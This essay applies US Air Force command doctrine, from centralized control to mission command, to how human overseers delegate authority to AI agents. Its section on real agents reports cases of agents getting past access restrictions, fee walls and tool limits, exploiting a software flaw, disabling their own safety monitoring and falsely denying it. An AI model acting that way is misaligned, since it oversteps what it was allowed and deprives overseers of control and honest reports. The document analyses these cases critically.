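# Centralized control, decentralized execution: air-power command doctrine as a model for delegating to AI agents

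## What the air-power doctrine says and how it changed

"Centralized control, decentralized execution" is a principle that the US Air Force long used to divide authority over military aircraft. One senior airman directs all the air power in a theatre of war, and the units that fly the missions decide how to fly them. The principle grew out of the Second World War and got its familiar wording in 1975. In 2021 the Air Force replaced it with "centralized command, distributed control, decentralized execution." Both formulas are doctrine, meaning officially agreed practice that guides officers without binding them.

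Humans who oversee AI agents also have to decide how much authority to delegate. These agents are AI models that use tools and memory to pursue a goal over many steps without approval for each one. Some officers and researchers propose that human overseers and AI agents divide authority much as commanders and their subordinates do. Most of them appeal to mission command, the broader military idea of stating a purpose and trusting subordinates to choose the means. Few cite the air-power formula itself, although it covers who allocates a scarce resource, which mission command leaves open.

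### Why airmen wanted one commander

In the First World War, armies often split their aircraft into small groups and attached each group to a ground unit. This made sense for spotting artillery fire, because observers and gunners who worked together every day came to trust each other. It was less suited to large operations. For the American drive on Saint-Mihiel, more than 1,500 aircraft flew under one officer, Billy Mitchell. Hinote (2009), in *Centralized Control and Decentralized Execution*, uses these two cases to show that the tension between centralized and decentralized control is as old as air warfare. Clint Hinote was then an Air Force lieutenant colonel who had recently led the strategy staff at the air headquarters for Iraq and Afghanistan.

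The North African campaign convinced most airmen that control of aircraft should be centralized. The Allies began the campaign with their aircraft scattered among several organisations, each with its own chain of command, and could not shift them quickly when the German air force attacked. Many soldiers died under air attack as a result. Arthur Tedder, a senior British air commander there, later wrote that air power in "penny packets" was worse than useless. In February 1943, his colleague Arthur Coningham lectured Allied generals in Tripoli on what the British had learned. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Doctrine by Sir Arthur* lists centralized authority for the air commander first among those lessons.

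Five months later the Americans made it a rule. The War Department's *Command and Employment of Air Power* (1943), also known as FM 100-20, ordered in capital letters that "control of available air power must be centralized". Aircraft can strike one part of a theatre today and a distant part tomorrow, so a single commander can concentrate them all against chosen areas in turn. Aircraft that belong to a ground unit in a quiet sector sit idle. The War Department therefore forbade theatre commanders to attach air units to ground units unless the ground units were operating independently or were isolated by distance or poor communications. The case for the 2021 revision starts from the same circumstance.

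Hinote gives two further motives for the rule. Airmen wanted independence from the Army, and a doctrine that put an airman in charge of all aircraft helped them pursue it. The second motive was economic, because commanders want more air support than the available aircraft can provide. If aircraft were plentiful, each ground commander could have their own supply, which would be somewhat less efficient but almost as effective, and nobody would need the doctrine. Hinote adds that the Air Force is partly responsible for the scarcity, since its leaders generally chose a few very capable aircraft over many cheaper ones.

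### The formula and its unstable wording

FM 100-20 did not discuss the value of decentralization. The Air Force, which became independent in 1947, added that idea in its first basic doctrine in 1953, which paired "centralized overall direction" with "decentralized control". During the Vietnam War, President Lyndon Johnson involved himself in the details of air strikes, and airmen wanted stronger protection for the people flying them, so the 1971 edition decentralized both control and execution. In 1975 the wording changed to centralized control and decentralized execution, and control remained centralized in the doctrine for more than four decades.

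Within four years, the same word had appeared on opposite sides of the formula. Hinote lists five traditional criticisms, starting with vagueness, and quotes an Army major, Mark Davis, who called the formula illogical because control is itself about execution. The other four are that the formula encourages commanders to meddle in tactics, that it divides command by function while joint doctrine unites it by objective, that constantly shifting aircraft keeps air and ground units from building trust, and that a distant headquarters answers requests too slowly.

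In practice, the air component commander, who leads the air forces in a theatre, recommended how much effort should go to each kind of mission. The joint force commander, who leads all the services there, decided. The air staff then turned the decision into numbers of flights and issued a daily air tasking order, and crews and local controllers worked out the remaining details.

### What happened in the air campaigns

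The Air Force saw the 1991 Gulf War as proof that the formula worked. Lieutenant General Charles Horner directed the air campaign as its single air component commander, and the 1992 edition of the service's doctrine said that one such officer should control all air power in a theatre. *Command in Air War* (Kometer, 2007), an Air Force navigator's MIT doctoral thesis on four wars from 1991 to 2003, gives a less tidy account. Horner's tasking order ran to more than 800 pages. Staff with remote terminals needed over 12 hours to download and print it, and the Navy, which lacked compatible equipment, had to deliver copies by helicopter. Horner did not want his headquarters involved in missions already under way. A new flight of aircraft entered the enemy-held areas every seven minutes, and the crews looked for their own targets.

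This restraint came partly from conviction and partly from the fact that headquarters could barely see or speak to aircraft in flight. On 14 February 1991 an officer shouted a warning that Iraq had launched a Scud missile, and wrote the launch site's coordinates on a sticky note. Eighteen minutes after the warning, the crew of a radar aircraft replied that they would divert four F-16s to the area. The coalition never managed to find and destroy the mobile launchers. The war is weaker evidence for the formula than the Air Force took it to be, because the coalition was far stronger than its enemy and nobody had yet tested whether a commander able to direct individual aircraft would refrain from doing so.

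Better communications soon tested the doctrine by letting senior commanders direct tactical details. Over Bosnia in 1995, a single air commander directed operations down to the tactical level. Hinote reports that his reason was political, since one atrocity from the air would have discredited NATO and weakened its threat. Over Kosovo in 1999, headquarters staff approved individual targets. On 11 May, two American A-10 pilots received puzzling radio orders to attack a building they believed was off limits under the rules, then to attack it again, then to hit a barn nearby. They learned only later that headquarters had been watching the site on video from a Predator drone. The attack went very well, and in this case headquarters did know more than the pilots, but such cases were few. A special team at the same headquarters hunted mobile air defences, and a briefing after the war listed just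 three successes.

By the 2003 invasion of Iraq, headquarters could direct individual strikes quickly. A targeting cell launched more than 50 rapid raids, some with only 15 minutes between intelligence tip and bomb. Yet when the air commander asked on the second day of the war how the campaign was going, his deputy chief of strategy could not tell him even what the air component had done. Kometer finds that as headquarters got better at steering single missions, it had more trouble judging the whole campaign, because time and attention went to the details on the screen.

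Kometer's account of Afghanistan describes a second problem. General Tommy Franks, the joint commander, kept decisions about targets at his own level, so the levels of command between him and the troops remained underdeveloped. During a large ground battle in Operation Anaconda in 2002, one gunship crew received direction from three agencies, none of which knew the full situation. Kometer recommended "depth" in command relationships, meaning that people at several levels should have both the authority and the information to coordinate. These are case histories, so they can't show how the same war would have gone under a different headquarters. But the same difficulty recurs across several campaigns with different commanders, which makes it hard to blame on personalities.

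### The 2021 revision

The Air Force eventually came to a similar conclusion. In the foreword to *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-0.1, Command and Control* (2025), it says that its "increasingly centralized approach to operations was an ill fit for peer conflict". An enemy of comparable strength can jam communications and attack headquarters. If every unit depends on one centre for its plans, losing that centre or the link to it stops them all.

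The new formula, introduced in 2021 in the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 1, The Air Force*, answers this by pulling apart two things that the older one had run together. The 2025 publication spells out the terms:

- Command is the authority and responsibility to lead an organisation in accomplishing a mission. It stays with one airman, the air component commander, who answers to the joint force commander for the use of air power.
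- Control is the authority to employ forces towards that mission. Distributing it means letting subordinate commanders plan, prepare, execute and assess operations themselves.
- Execution is narrower. A subordinate with execution authority adapts the tasks of an assigned mission, acting on the superior's authority, while the superior keeps the right to change the mission's purpose.

Distributed control gives a subordinate more authority than decentralized execution does. Under decentralized execution, the "mission commander" of a large strike formation plans and leads the flight but does not command the units taking part, and all of the mission commander's authority comes from the air component commander. A wing commander with distributed control can also decide, within the superior's intent, which operations the wing should mount and whether they are working.

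Something like this existed long before it had a name. In the Southwest Pacific during the Second World War, General George Kenney stayed in Brisbane beside the theatre commander and sent a subordinate, Ennis Whitehead, forward to New Guinea. Whitehead could change missions according to the weather, new intelligence or the number of aircraft fit to fly. Kenney set up this forward headquarters because the situation required it, and Hinote notes that no American air doctrine of the time provided for one.

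The 2021 publication also made mission command the central principle of air power. The US Army had defined the term in 2008 as the conduct of military operations "through decentralized execution based on mission orders", and the joint definition shared by all the services is nearly identical. The US Air Force defined it more broadly, as an approach to command and control that empowers subordinates to make decisions so that they can carry out the commander's intent flexibly and quickly. Under its six principles, commanders and subordinates build mutual trust and a shared understanding of the situation. The commander states a clear intent and, where appropriate, uses mission-type orders, which set out what to achieve and why but do not necessarily prescribe how. Subordinates exercise disciplined initiative when their orders no longer fit the situation. Commanders accept prudent risk after weighing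 it with the people who will take it.

The doctrine has changed less than its new wording suggests. The 2021 publication still says that air power must be "centrally controlled by an Airman", a few pages before the formula that centralizes only command. In January 2025 the U.S. Air Force wrote that it used distributed control "on a conditional basis" and that centralized control through the theatre's air operations centre remained the preferred method. Making distributed control the standard was a goal for future operations. The doctrine still favours centralized control where communications are good, or where a subordinate headquarters lacks the staff and equipment to run operations.

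### How far to decentralize

Greg Galey, an Air Force major, thinks the service has not gone nearly far enough. Galey (2026) starts from the 2021 framework and calls its principles "under-realized in practice" in *Shared Understanding, Distributed Judgment*, a paper published in July by the Mitchell Institute, an air-power research group. He argues that commanders have built networks that let them see everything, and have come to feel obliged to make decisions because they can observe the action. Galey distinguishes information from permission, and would have everyone share the same picture while leaving decisions with whoever is closest to the action.

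Galey borrows the supporting theory from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who studied accidents in complex systems. In a tightly coupled system, each step depends on the one before and there is little slack, so a small failure spreads. A chain of approvals is tightly coupled because one delayed answer holds up everything behind it. Galey's main example is the Battle of Britain. Radar stations and observers fed a common picture to all of Fighter Command, and local sector stations, not London, launched the fighters and guided them to the enemy. To answer the objection that defence is simpler than attack, he cites the Normandy invasion, in which local air commanders redirected fighter-bombers without waiting for higher headquarters. Top commanders would still make decisions that involve a high risk of escalation, extremely scarce assets or irreversible strategic consequences. Anyone who wanted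 to keep any other decision would have to justify keeping it.

Galey draws his cases from campaigns that succeeded, so they don't show how often the same design fails. There is also good evidence for central direction. In September 2006, NATO forces attacked a Taliban stronghold near Kandahar and soon needed more air support than planned, while two other operations in Afghanistan also needed aircraft. The air component commander moved aircraft between all three and had an aircraft carrier repositioned off Pakistan, which no local commander had the authority or the overview to do. At the battle, the pilots worked directly with controllers on the ground. Hinote contrasts this with Iraq's Anbar province, where the Marines kept their own aircraft and ranked their own requests. Nobody could tell whether the least urgent request filled in Anbar mattered more than the most urgent one refused in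 Baghdad. The difficulty of comparing requests is real, though Hinote is not a neutral witness, because he had worked in the headquarters that wanted those aircraft.

Local freedom can also go wrong slowly. In April 1994 two American F-15 pilots shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. Kometer, drawing on a study by Scott Snook, traces the accident to units that had each drifted from the common procedures because the shortcuts were convenient and did no harm on ordinary days. The helicopter crews worked from a different version of the tasking order and could not talk to the fighters by radio. A crew aboard a radar aircraft was in contact with both and did not step in. The accident is stronger evidence against neglected delegation than against delegation itself, because nobody had decided to give the units that freedom or was checking how they used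 it.

Both sides accept that the right balance varies. Hinote says a commander should set it by asking what kind of operation it is, at which level flexibility matters most, how many aircraft there are, how far their effects reach, and who has the best view of the situation. Who has the best view can change, so a fixed rule won't always work, as the A-10 pilots over Kosovo found.

### From aircrew to AI agents

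The Air Force wrote both formulas for people commanding people. Carried over to AI agents, the basic correspondence looks like this:

| Air operations | AI agents |
|---|---|
| The commander, who sets the purpose and answers for the outcome | The overseer, the person or organisation that gives an agent its task and answers for the result |
| Aircraft, which the commander shares out among missions | Computing power, money, and access to accounts, data and tools |
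| Aircrew, who decide how to fly the mission | The agents, which choose the steps of the task |

The middle row fits least well. Computing power and money are limited, as aircraft are, and an overseer who lets every team of agents claim its own share will split them into penny packets. Access to a bank account or a database does not run out with use, so the reason to hold it centrally is the harm that a mistake could do, which is closer to Galey's exceptions than to Tedder's complaint.

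The two formulas also differ in what the overseer keeps. Under the older one, the overseer sets the goal, makes the overall plan, and allocates all resources and shifts them as work proceeds, while agents decide only how to complete the tasks they receive. Under the newer one, the overseer keeps the goal, the responsibility and the right to change the mission, but may hand planning, allocation within set limits and the assessment of results to a level in between. In the Air Force, that level consists of commanders with their own staffs and units. With AI agents, it could be a human team leader or another agent that directs the rest. An overseer who chooses the agent delegates planning, allocation and assessment to AI, as well as execution.

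## Giving an agent a purpose instead of detailed instructions

A mission-type order leaves most of the method to the subordinate instead of fixing the details in advance. Strategic Air Command did the opposite for the B-52 raids on Hanoi in December 1972, planning most of the missions from its headquarters in Nebraska. It sent the bombers in from the same direction and at the same altitude on successive attacks, banned evasive manoeuvres during bomb runs, and prescribed how steeply to bank in the turn afterwards. The crews knew that these rules were causing losses, but headquarters would not take their advice. North Vietnamese defences shot down or damaged 24 B-52s. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 1-1, Mission Command* (2023) uses the raids as a warning against over-detailed orders. The Air Force still wants that rigidity for nuclear weapons, where every crew has to act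 in the same way.

An overseer can likewise give an AI agent either a fixed list of steps or a purpose. A fixed list is predictable, but it fails if a file is missing or a web page has changed, and writing it can take as long as doing the job. An agent that knows the purpose can look for another way to achieve it. Because the agent may also find a way that the overseer would not have allowed, a mission-type order contains more than a purpose.

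### The parts of a mission-type order

During the 1991 Gulf War, Brigadier General Lee Downer commanded a wing of mixed aircraft at Incirlik in Turkey. The Turkish government allowed combat flights only after the air campaign had started, so the coalition's air headquarters had planned mostly without him. The headquarters ordered him to open a second front in northern Iraq whenever possible.

Besides the purpose, an order describes the desired outcome, so that the subordinate can tell when the job is done. Downer had to deny the Iraqi air force a refuge in the north, tie down ground forces near the Turkish border, and attack nuclear, biological and chemical facilities. He chose how to do this. His wing planned attacks four to seven days ahead and flew 50 to 60 combat sorties a day. Headquarters kept authority over his plans and occasionally gave him a specific task.

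The commander also states how much risk is acceptable. A small risk may be too much if the reward is doubtful, and an extreme risk may be worth taking for a vital objective. Subordinates must not accept more risk than their commander allows, partly because they can't always see how much harm a mistake would do at a higher level. For an AI agent, the risk might be wasted money or lost data.

Air Force usage distinguishes two kinds of limits that everyday English does not. A restraint is something the subordinate must not do, and a constraint is something the subordinate must do. For an AI agent, "don't email customers" is a restraint, and "run the tests before you submit the code" is a constraint. An agent can break a constraint by doing nothing, so an overseer who looks only at what the agent did may miss the failure.

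Before starting, the subordinate gives a "back brief", explaining in their own words what they take the mission to be, how they plan to carry it out and which limits apply. This exposes misunderstandings while they are still easy to fix. An AI agent can give a back brief in seconds.

Events may overtake an order once the work is under way. Under disciplined initiative, the subordinate then acts without waiting for new orders, but stays within the commander's intent. The U.S. Air Force wrote in 2025 that in recent combat operations, this freedom had taken the form of conditional permissions, such as "if this, then you can do that". It now rejects that approach because modern warfare requires subordinates to have more latitude than any list of such permissions can give them.

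The U.S. Air Force advises in its 2021 doctrine that mission-type orders work best when commanders can reasonably expect the assumptions behind their intent to stay valid during the operation. If those assumptions hold, subordinates can use their initiative when something unforeseen means the assigned task no longer makes sense. For example, a driver who finds a bridge closed can take another road to the hospital. If the hospital itself has closed, the driver needs to know why the trip mattered, and probably needs to ask. An AI agent may work on a task for days, and the reason for the task may lapse in that time, so it helps to write the assumptions into the order.

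### Whether the principles apply to machines

In *Mission Command and Armed Robotic Systems Command and Control* (2020), security researcher Robert Bunker started from the premise that mission command is only for humans who command other humans. He argued that machines feel no fear or camaraderie and do not understand honour or self-sacrifice. According to AUSA, the army association that published the paper, he called for "a full-on review" of how AI would operate under the doctrine.

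Bunker assessed whether machines could meet each of the US Army's seven principles, and Viher (2020), a Croatian officer who reviewed the paper, summarizes his conclusions. Bunker thought machines could meet the principles of competence and risk acceptance, because they can calculate both. He thought they could handle intent, orders and disciplined initiative only where a problem had a clear mathematical definition. In his view, they could share an understanding of logic but not of morality, and they could not build trust, because it grows from emotion and common experience. Computers had by then beaten people at chess, Go and poker, which all have fixed rules, but Bunker judged them much worse than people at dealing with the complexity of a battlefield. He was writing before general-purpose AI agents could take orders in ordinary English, so his doubts about orders and intent are now mainly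 of historical interest.

In April 2026, four researchers in Australia revised Bunker's assessment. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) proposes that military robots should work under a human commander's intent, without a human constantly supervising each action. The researchers compared their verdicts with Bunker's on six principles, leaving out competence.

| Principle | Bunker | Hepworth and colleagues |
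|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | No | No |
| Shared understanding | In part | Yes, as functional confidence |
| Commander's intent | In part | Yes |
| Mission orders | In part | Yes |
| Disciplined initiative | In part | Yes, within set bounds |
| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes |

The upgrades are based on recent advances in AI, a literature review and a story about a robot vehicle, which Hepworth and colleagues label as fiction. The story can show that the principles make sense for a machine, but not that a real machine would follow them. Hepworth and colleagues also concede that researchers have not defined a machine's understanding, let alone measured it, so a "yes" for shared understanding seems premature.

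### A detour without permission

In the story, a munition hits an armoured vehicle and leaves a soldier unconscious and urgently needing surgery. Enemy air defences rule out an air evacuation, and an ordinary land evacuation would take more soldiers out of the fight. The commander decides to use an uncrewed ground vehicle, which offers a fast route across open ground, a partly covered track, and a well-hidden path that is steep and slow.

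The commander picks the covered track and gives the order aloud. The vehicle must put concealment ahead of speed and report at once if its exposure to detection rises above normal limits. If leaving the planned route adds more than 5% to the total travel time, it must notify the commander and make a recommendation. The vehicle confirms the mission, route and limits in a back brief. This order is less open than Downer's because the commander has settled part of the method by choosing the route.

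The dry track throws up more dust than expected, so the vehicle slows down to stay hidden. This adds 2 to 3% to the journey, which is within its limit. The vehicle sends a short message, and the commander agrees. Then a fallen tree blocks the track. The other paths would all exceed the limit, so the vehicle tries to report that it needs a detour that adds 7% and that the casualty is stable, but it is in a radio dead zone and the message doesn't get through. It sends a second message saying that it is going ahead, and takes the detour. The commander gets the news partway through the detour and approves it.

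Hepworth and colleagues present this as disciplined initiative, much as a commander would expect from a human team. The order's wording partly supports this. The 5% rule is a constraint, because it requires the vehicle to notify the commander, and nothing in the order forbids a longer detour. The vehicle tried twice to make contact and had no instructions for what to do if contact failed. Its purpose was clear throughout, and waiting beside the tree would not have helped get a wounded soldier to surgery under cover. The Air Force also rejects the kind of arrangement in which a subordinate halts at every gap in a list of permissions.

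The first argument for calling this a breach is that the commander asked for a "recommendation" and so presumably meant to make the decision. Hepworth and colleagues themselves write that the vehicle exceeded its risk threshold and that the detour was originally unapproved. Under the Air Force's rule, a subordinate can't accept extra risk on the commander's behalf, and the vehicle reported a higher chance of mechanical trouble. The casualty was stable, which left some time. The commander may also have known something about the detour that the vehicle didn't, such as where the enemy was. Hepworth and colleagues don't consider whether the vehicle could have driven back to where it last had a signal.

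The commander's later approval doesn't settle the matter, because it came when the vehicle was already moving and the soldier was still alive. The decision should be judged on the information the vehicle had at the tree. On that basis, "disciplined initiative" is the better description, but only just, and mainly because the commander's order didn't say whether the vehicle had authority to act if it lost communications. One more sentence could have granted or refused that authority in advance.

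It's also unclear whether the earlier slowdown counts towards the 5% figure. If each change counts separately, three delays of 3% would all go unreported, even though together they add 9%.

### Real agents and the limits in their way

Some real agents also keep going when they reach a limit. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases from the company's own testing and everyday work in which its AI model, Claude, did things nobody intended. In some, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. In others, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. It reached data that required a fee or an access token, and it used link-shortening services to get past limits on its own browsing tool. Some cases involved US government websites.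 Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal, but Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

A fee or a tool limit differs from the tree that blocked the robot vehicle because somebody put it there on purpose. It amounts to a restraint even if the overseer never mentioned it, and an agent that goes around it shows initiative without discipline. The overseer may share the blame if they asked for data that the agent had no legitimate way to get. The Air Force warns that subordinates may likewise go beyond their restraints when they lack the authority to do their job.

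OpenAI described a different mistake in the same month. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) reported two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of them then falsely denied it. OpenAI thought this might be a harmless excess of persistence, but had no satisfying explanation. The fictional vehicle, by contrast, tried to tell its commander about every change of plan. Both companies reported selected failures, so their accounts show that an agent can infer permission its overseer didn't mean to give, but not how often agents behave this way.

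### What training supplies and an overseer must write down

People in the same service usually don't need such things spelled out. On 11 September 2001, Lieutenant Colonel Brad Webb was on the American east coast with seven Air Force helicopters. For the next seven days he and his crews worked from the order "go help Americans" and never asked headquarters for more guidance. They supported medical teams and rescuers at the World Trade Center and the Pentagon, often flying through dust that grounded police and civilian helicopters.

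Three words were enough because the crews already knew the rest. They had trained for rescue work, knew how to coordinate with the federal search teams, and had a good idea of what their commanders would accept. The Air Force builds this common knowledge through training, mentoring and shared experience. It advises leaving out of an order whatever subordinates can work out for themselves, and it expects the statement of intent to get shorter as competence and trust grow.

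*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) argues that an AI agent can't acquire that knowledge in the same way. It hasn't grown up in a profession and has no unwritten knowledge of the organisation to draw on. A manager can ask a human subordinate whether they see why something matters, and correct them if they don't. The same conversation with an AI agent may not change how it acts afterwards. This also weakens the back brief. An agent that restates its orders correctly shows that it can describe the limits, but this is weaker evidence that it will keep to them.

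Baum and colleagues give the example of an AI secretary that answers email and arranges meetings for the head of a research group. It has a good reason for each meeting it declines, such as a full calendar or a minor topic. But over a week, the refusals fall disproportionately on students, because they tend to ask at short notice. The head cares about mentoring and would never have agreed to this. Checking the decisions one by one wouldn't reveal the pattern, just as a limit on each delay wouldn't reveal a run of small delays.

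Their remedy is a written "normative agenda", which the overseer prepares before the agent starts. It has four kinds of content, three of which resemble parts of a mission-type order. The entries below for the secretary are illustrations.

| What the overseer writes down | Nearest part of a mission-type order | Possible entry for the AI secretary |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes, and which comes first if they conflict | Purpose and desired outcome | Keep my correspondence moving, and put students before journalists |
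| Boundaries of authority | Restraints | Never forward an unpublished manuscript |
| Considerations for cases that no rule settles | None, since training and culture supply them | Mentoring is a central part of my job |
| Triggers for handing a decision back | Constraints to report | Ask me before you turn down the same student twice |

The considerations are the main addition. Acceptable risk has no row of its own and appears only in the triggers, some of which depend on how much is at stake. An overseer who takes items from both lists would do better to state acceptable risk separately.

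Nobody can write all this down completely. A secretary with permission to decline unsolicited press requests might get one from a journalist who is also an old collaborator, and no list of exceptions covers every such case. Baum and colleagues propose that the overseer start with what can be put into words, review what the agent did, and revise the agenda for the next round. This works well for a secretary, whose mistakes are mostly small and recoverable, but less well for an agent whose first serious mistake can't be undone. Writing and reviewing also take up some of the time the overseer hoped to save by delegating.

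### When the agent can work out the purpose

Baum and colleagues may be underrating current models. Models learn from a great deal of human writing about how professionals behave, and they are getting better at inferring what people want from a short request. A capable model could probably guess that a research supervisor shouldn't keep turning her students away. On this view, an AI agent has something like a general education, though not a career in one organisation, and a good model needs fewer written considerations for the same reason that an experienced officer needs a shorter order.

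OpenAI moved in this direction on 29 October 2026 with *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which revised its public description of how its models should behave. The update removed much of the detailed guidance on style because OpenAI thinks more capable models need judgment when instructions don't cover a situation. The models must first stay within firm boundaries set by OpenAI and remain subject to human oversight. Within those boundaries, their behavior should be based on faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI wants them to treat instructions as evidence of that intent, and ordinarily as the clearest signal of what people value.

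A mission-type order has much the same ranking. The restraints always apply, the commander's intent comes second, and the subordinate may adapt the assigned tasks to serve that intent. In both cases, a subordinate who follows an instruction to the letter but defeats its purpose has done the job badly.

The Model Spec sets out how OpenAI wants its models to behave, which is not evidence that they do. OpenAI's account of agents weakening their monitoring had come out only nine days earlier. Those agents read too much permission into ordinary instructions. A better grasp of intent might prevent that, but giving a model more freedom to look past the wording of its instructions also gives it more room to make the same mistake. Anthropic's cases are harder to attribute to poor inference. An agent that bypasses a fee to reach some data has correctly inferred that somebody wants the data, and a better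 guess at the purpose would not by itself stop it from bypassing the fee. An overseer can reasonably leave more of the purpose for a capable agent to infer, but should still write down the restraints.

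## Dividing authority and keeping the power to intervene

In a mission-type order, a commander tells a subordinate what to achieve and within which limits. The order doesn't specify how many aircraft the subordinate gets or how headquarters can step in once the mission has begun.

### How commanders share out aircraft

The U.S. Air Force tells the air component commander to use scarce aircraft where they contribute most to the joint commander's most critical objectives, and to guard against accidentally diluting their effect.

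The air operations centre turns those priorities into a daily plan. Its intelligence staff nominate targets, and its mobility staff plan the airlift and refuelling. A planning division draws up a master attack plan and uses it to write the air tasking order, which assigns the day's missions to units. Another division runs the current day's order and changes it when necessary. A strategy team assesses the results to inform later plans.

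A central view of operations helps most when the plan collapses. In April 2010, ash from an Icelandic volcano closed much of Europe's airspace while the Air Force was supplying a surge of operations in Afghanistan and Iraq. One operations centre managed the response, eventually rerouting more than 600 missions and moving over 47,000 people. No single crew could have known which airfields and tankers the others needed.

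An overseer with several teams of agents can treat computing power and money in much the same way, by ranking the tasks, giving each a budget for a fixed period and keeping a reserve. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, by the Google DeepMind researchers Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), proposes a framework in which urgent tasks can take resources from less important ones. The paper notes that too much reallocation is wasteful, since a task might bounce between agents barely qualified for it, and suggests a waiting period before a task can be reassigned again. It also warns that a central dispatcher would become a bottleneck and a single point of failure, a concern the Air Force has about its own operations centres. It proposes instead a market in which agents bid for tasks. That would relieve the dispatcher, but somebody would still have to decide how much each task was worth.

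Permissions need to be divided more finely than budgets. An air-defence commander can separately delegate the authority to identify an aircraft, to commit fighters against it and to engage it. An overseer could likewise let an agent flag a suspicious payment but not freeze the account. Tomašev and colleagues would give agents standing permissions for routine, reversible work. For high-stakes work, access would last only as long as the task, with human approval where appropriate. An agent that delegated part of its task would pass on only the permissions that part needed, so an attacker who took over the last agent in the chain couldn't reach everything the first one could.

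### Who is ready to receive authority

Before distributing control, an air component commander considers whether the subordinate has the "authority, capability, and capacity" to run the operation. The U.S. Air Force doesn't define these terms separately, but illustrates them with its account of Lee Downer's wing in Turkey. An order gave Downer the northern front. His wing could produce its own air tasking order and had its own strike, refuelling, reconnaissance and rescue aircraft, so it could attack without outside help. Few units could do this today. The Air Force says its lower levels lack the support and resources to run separate command processes, and it is developing smaller operations centres to fix this.

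An AI agent's authority consists of its permissions and credentials. Its capability is whether it can do this kind of work reliably, and its capacity is whether it has enough money, computing power and time to finish. An agent can meet one of these requirements and fail another. For example, a capable agent with too small a budget may abandon a database migration halfway, and an agent with every necessary password may still be bad at migrating databases.

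Capability is the hardest part to judge because success at one task is weak evidence of success at another. The Air Force distributes control operation by operation, so a unit may control one operation while the air component commander keeps control of another. Tomašev and colleagues similarly suggest giving agents separate credentials for particular skills. They point out that an agent could inflate a single reputation score by accepting only easy jobs.

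In one scheme, agents earn autonomy. An agent that has built little trust works under mandatory oversight and a cap on transaction value, while one with a strong reputation works with minimal intervention. This is sensible where mistakes are small and frequent enough to produce a meaningful record. A thousand correct refunds of $20 are weak evidence of how an agent would handle a $2 million transfer, and the record becomes less informative whenever the developer updates the underlying model.

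An agent may be good at a task but poor at choosing other agents to help with it. Tomašev and colleagues would therefore separate permission to delegate from permission to do the task, and have an outside verifier approve the transfer if the agent can't judge its helpers.

The Air Force places delegation on a scale from centralized to increasingly distributed control. Control is more distributed when more levels below the theatre headquarters have authority to run the whole process of planning, preparing, executing and assessing. Control tends to stay near the top when communications are good or a subordinate headquarters is weak.

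Read literally, this would favour centralized control for most AI agents, since an agent in a data centre rarely loses contact with its overseer. But the overseer may not have time to read its messages. The doctrine also gives span of control, the number of subordinates one person can supervise effectively, as a reason to delegate. Tomašev and colleagues call it crucial to establish how many agents a human expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or error, but they don't give a number. The number would vary with the task, as it does for human managers.

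### Agents that create and direct other agents

The mission commander of a strike formation may direct dozens of aircraft but has only execution authority. Likewise, an agent that divides a translation job among helpers, even 50 of them, is practicing decentralized execution, because the overseer has already decided what the job is.

The agent moves into distributed control if it can decide which jobs to start, shift money between them and judge whether they are succeeding. "Translate this manual" only requires an agent to divide up a task, while "run our customer support" requires distributed control. An agent can also drift from the first role into the second. If an overseer asks it to speed up a website, and it concludes that the company needs a new database and sets helpers to work on one, it is now choosing operations rather than dividing up the task it was given.

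Strictly, the doctrine wouldn't allow an AI agent to hold distributed control, because control passes only from one commander to another. Overseers don't have to follow this rule, but it's a good default. An agent that directs others should have only execution authority, unless the overseer has deliberately given it more.

Software can enforce part of this. *Overlaying Governance*, by Ibrahim and Li of Huawei (2026), distinguishes six types of delegation to agents.

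| Type | What the agent receives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Full | All the authority of the person delegating | Act for me in everything |
| Scoped | Authority over some actions or resources | Edit proposals but not budgets |
| Conditional | Authority while a condition holds | Read my email only on the office network |
| Temporal | Authority for a set time | Use this account until 5 p.m. |
| Depth-bounded | Authority to delegate only a set number of steps further | Use helpers, but they may not create their own |
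| Group | Authority that several people must approve | Pay this invoice once two managers agree |

One system checks permissions each time an agent asks for access. Suppose Bob, an engineer with permission to read a folder of designs, delegates to an agent for an hour. The agent can open the folder only if a chain of delegation leads back to a person who may read it, and only while the agent is working in an approved area, such as the engineering department's files. Access ends when the hour is up or the agent's session leaves that area. An ordinary access token is less flexible because its contents are fixed when it is issued.

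The depth limit closely resembles the Air Force's scale, since both count levels of delegation. An agent with a limit of zero can't delegate, and an agent with a limit of one can delegate to helpers that can't delegate further. The limit doesn't restrict the number of helpers, so an agent with a limit of one could still create a thousand of them. The overseer therefore needs a budget cap as well.

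Ibrahim and Li prove that, under their rules, agents can gain access only through a valid chain and an approved area. These limits help against hidden instructions in documents, which can trick an agent into misusing its access, because the limits don't depend on the agent's judgment. The proof doesn't establish that an agent will use its access well, so an agent with permission to edit a proposal can still ruin it.

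### Authority that depends on conditions

In the Air Force, a subordinate holds a conditions-based authority only when conditions in an approved plan are met, often for a limited time. A plan might let a wing commander choose targets if contact with headquarters fails, and return that choice to headquarters once contact resumes.

A conditions-based authority can let a subordinate use judgment across a whole area of decisions once its conditions are met. This makes it different from the "if this, then you can do that" permissions that the Air Force rejects, although both depend on conditions. The rejected permissions allow only particular actions, so a subordinate has to stop whenever something happens that they don't cover. The fictional evacuation vehicle needed a conditions-based authority for its radio dead zone.

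The condition for letting an AI agent act alone has to be something that software can check, such as whether an hour has passed or where a request came from. Under a rule like "Act alone if waiting would hurt the customer", the agent decides for itself whether its authority has begun, which gives it much more freedom than the wording suggests. An overseer may still want to grant that freedom, but shouldn't count the rule as a safeguard.

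The U.S. Air Force also advises commanders to practice using delegated authorities before communications fail. An overseer could do the same with an agent by cutting off its communications in a test environment and watching what it does.

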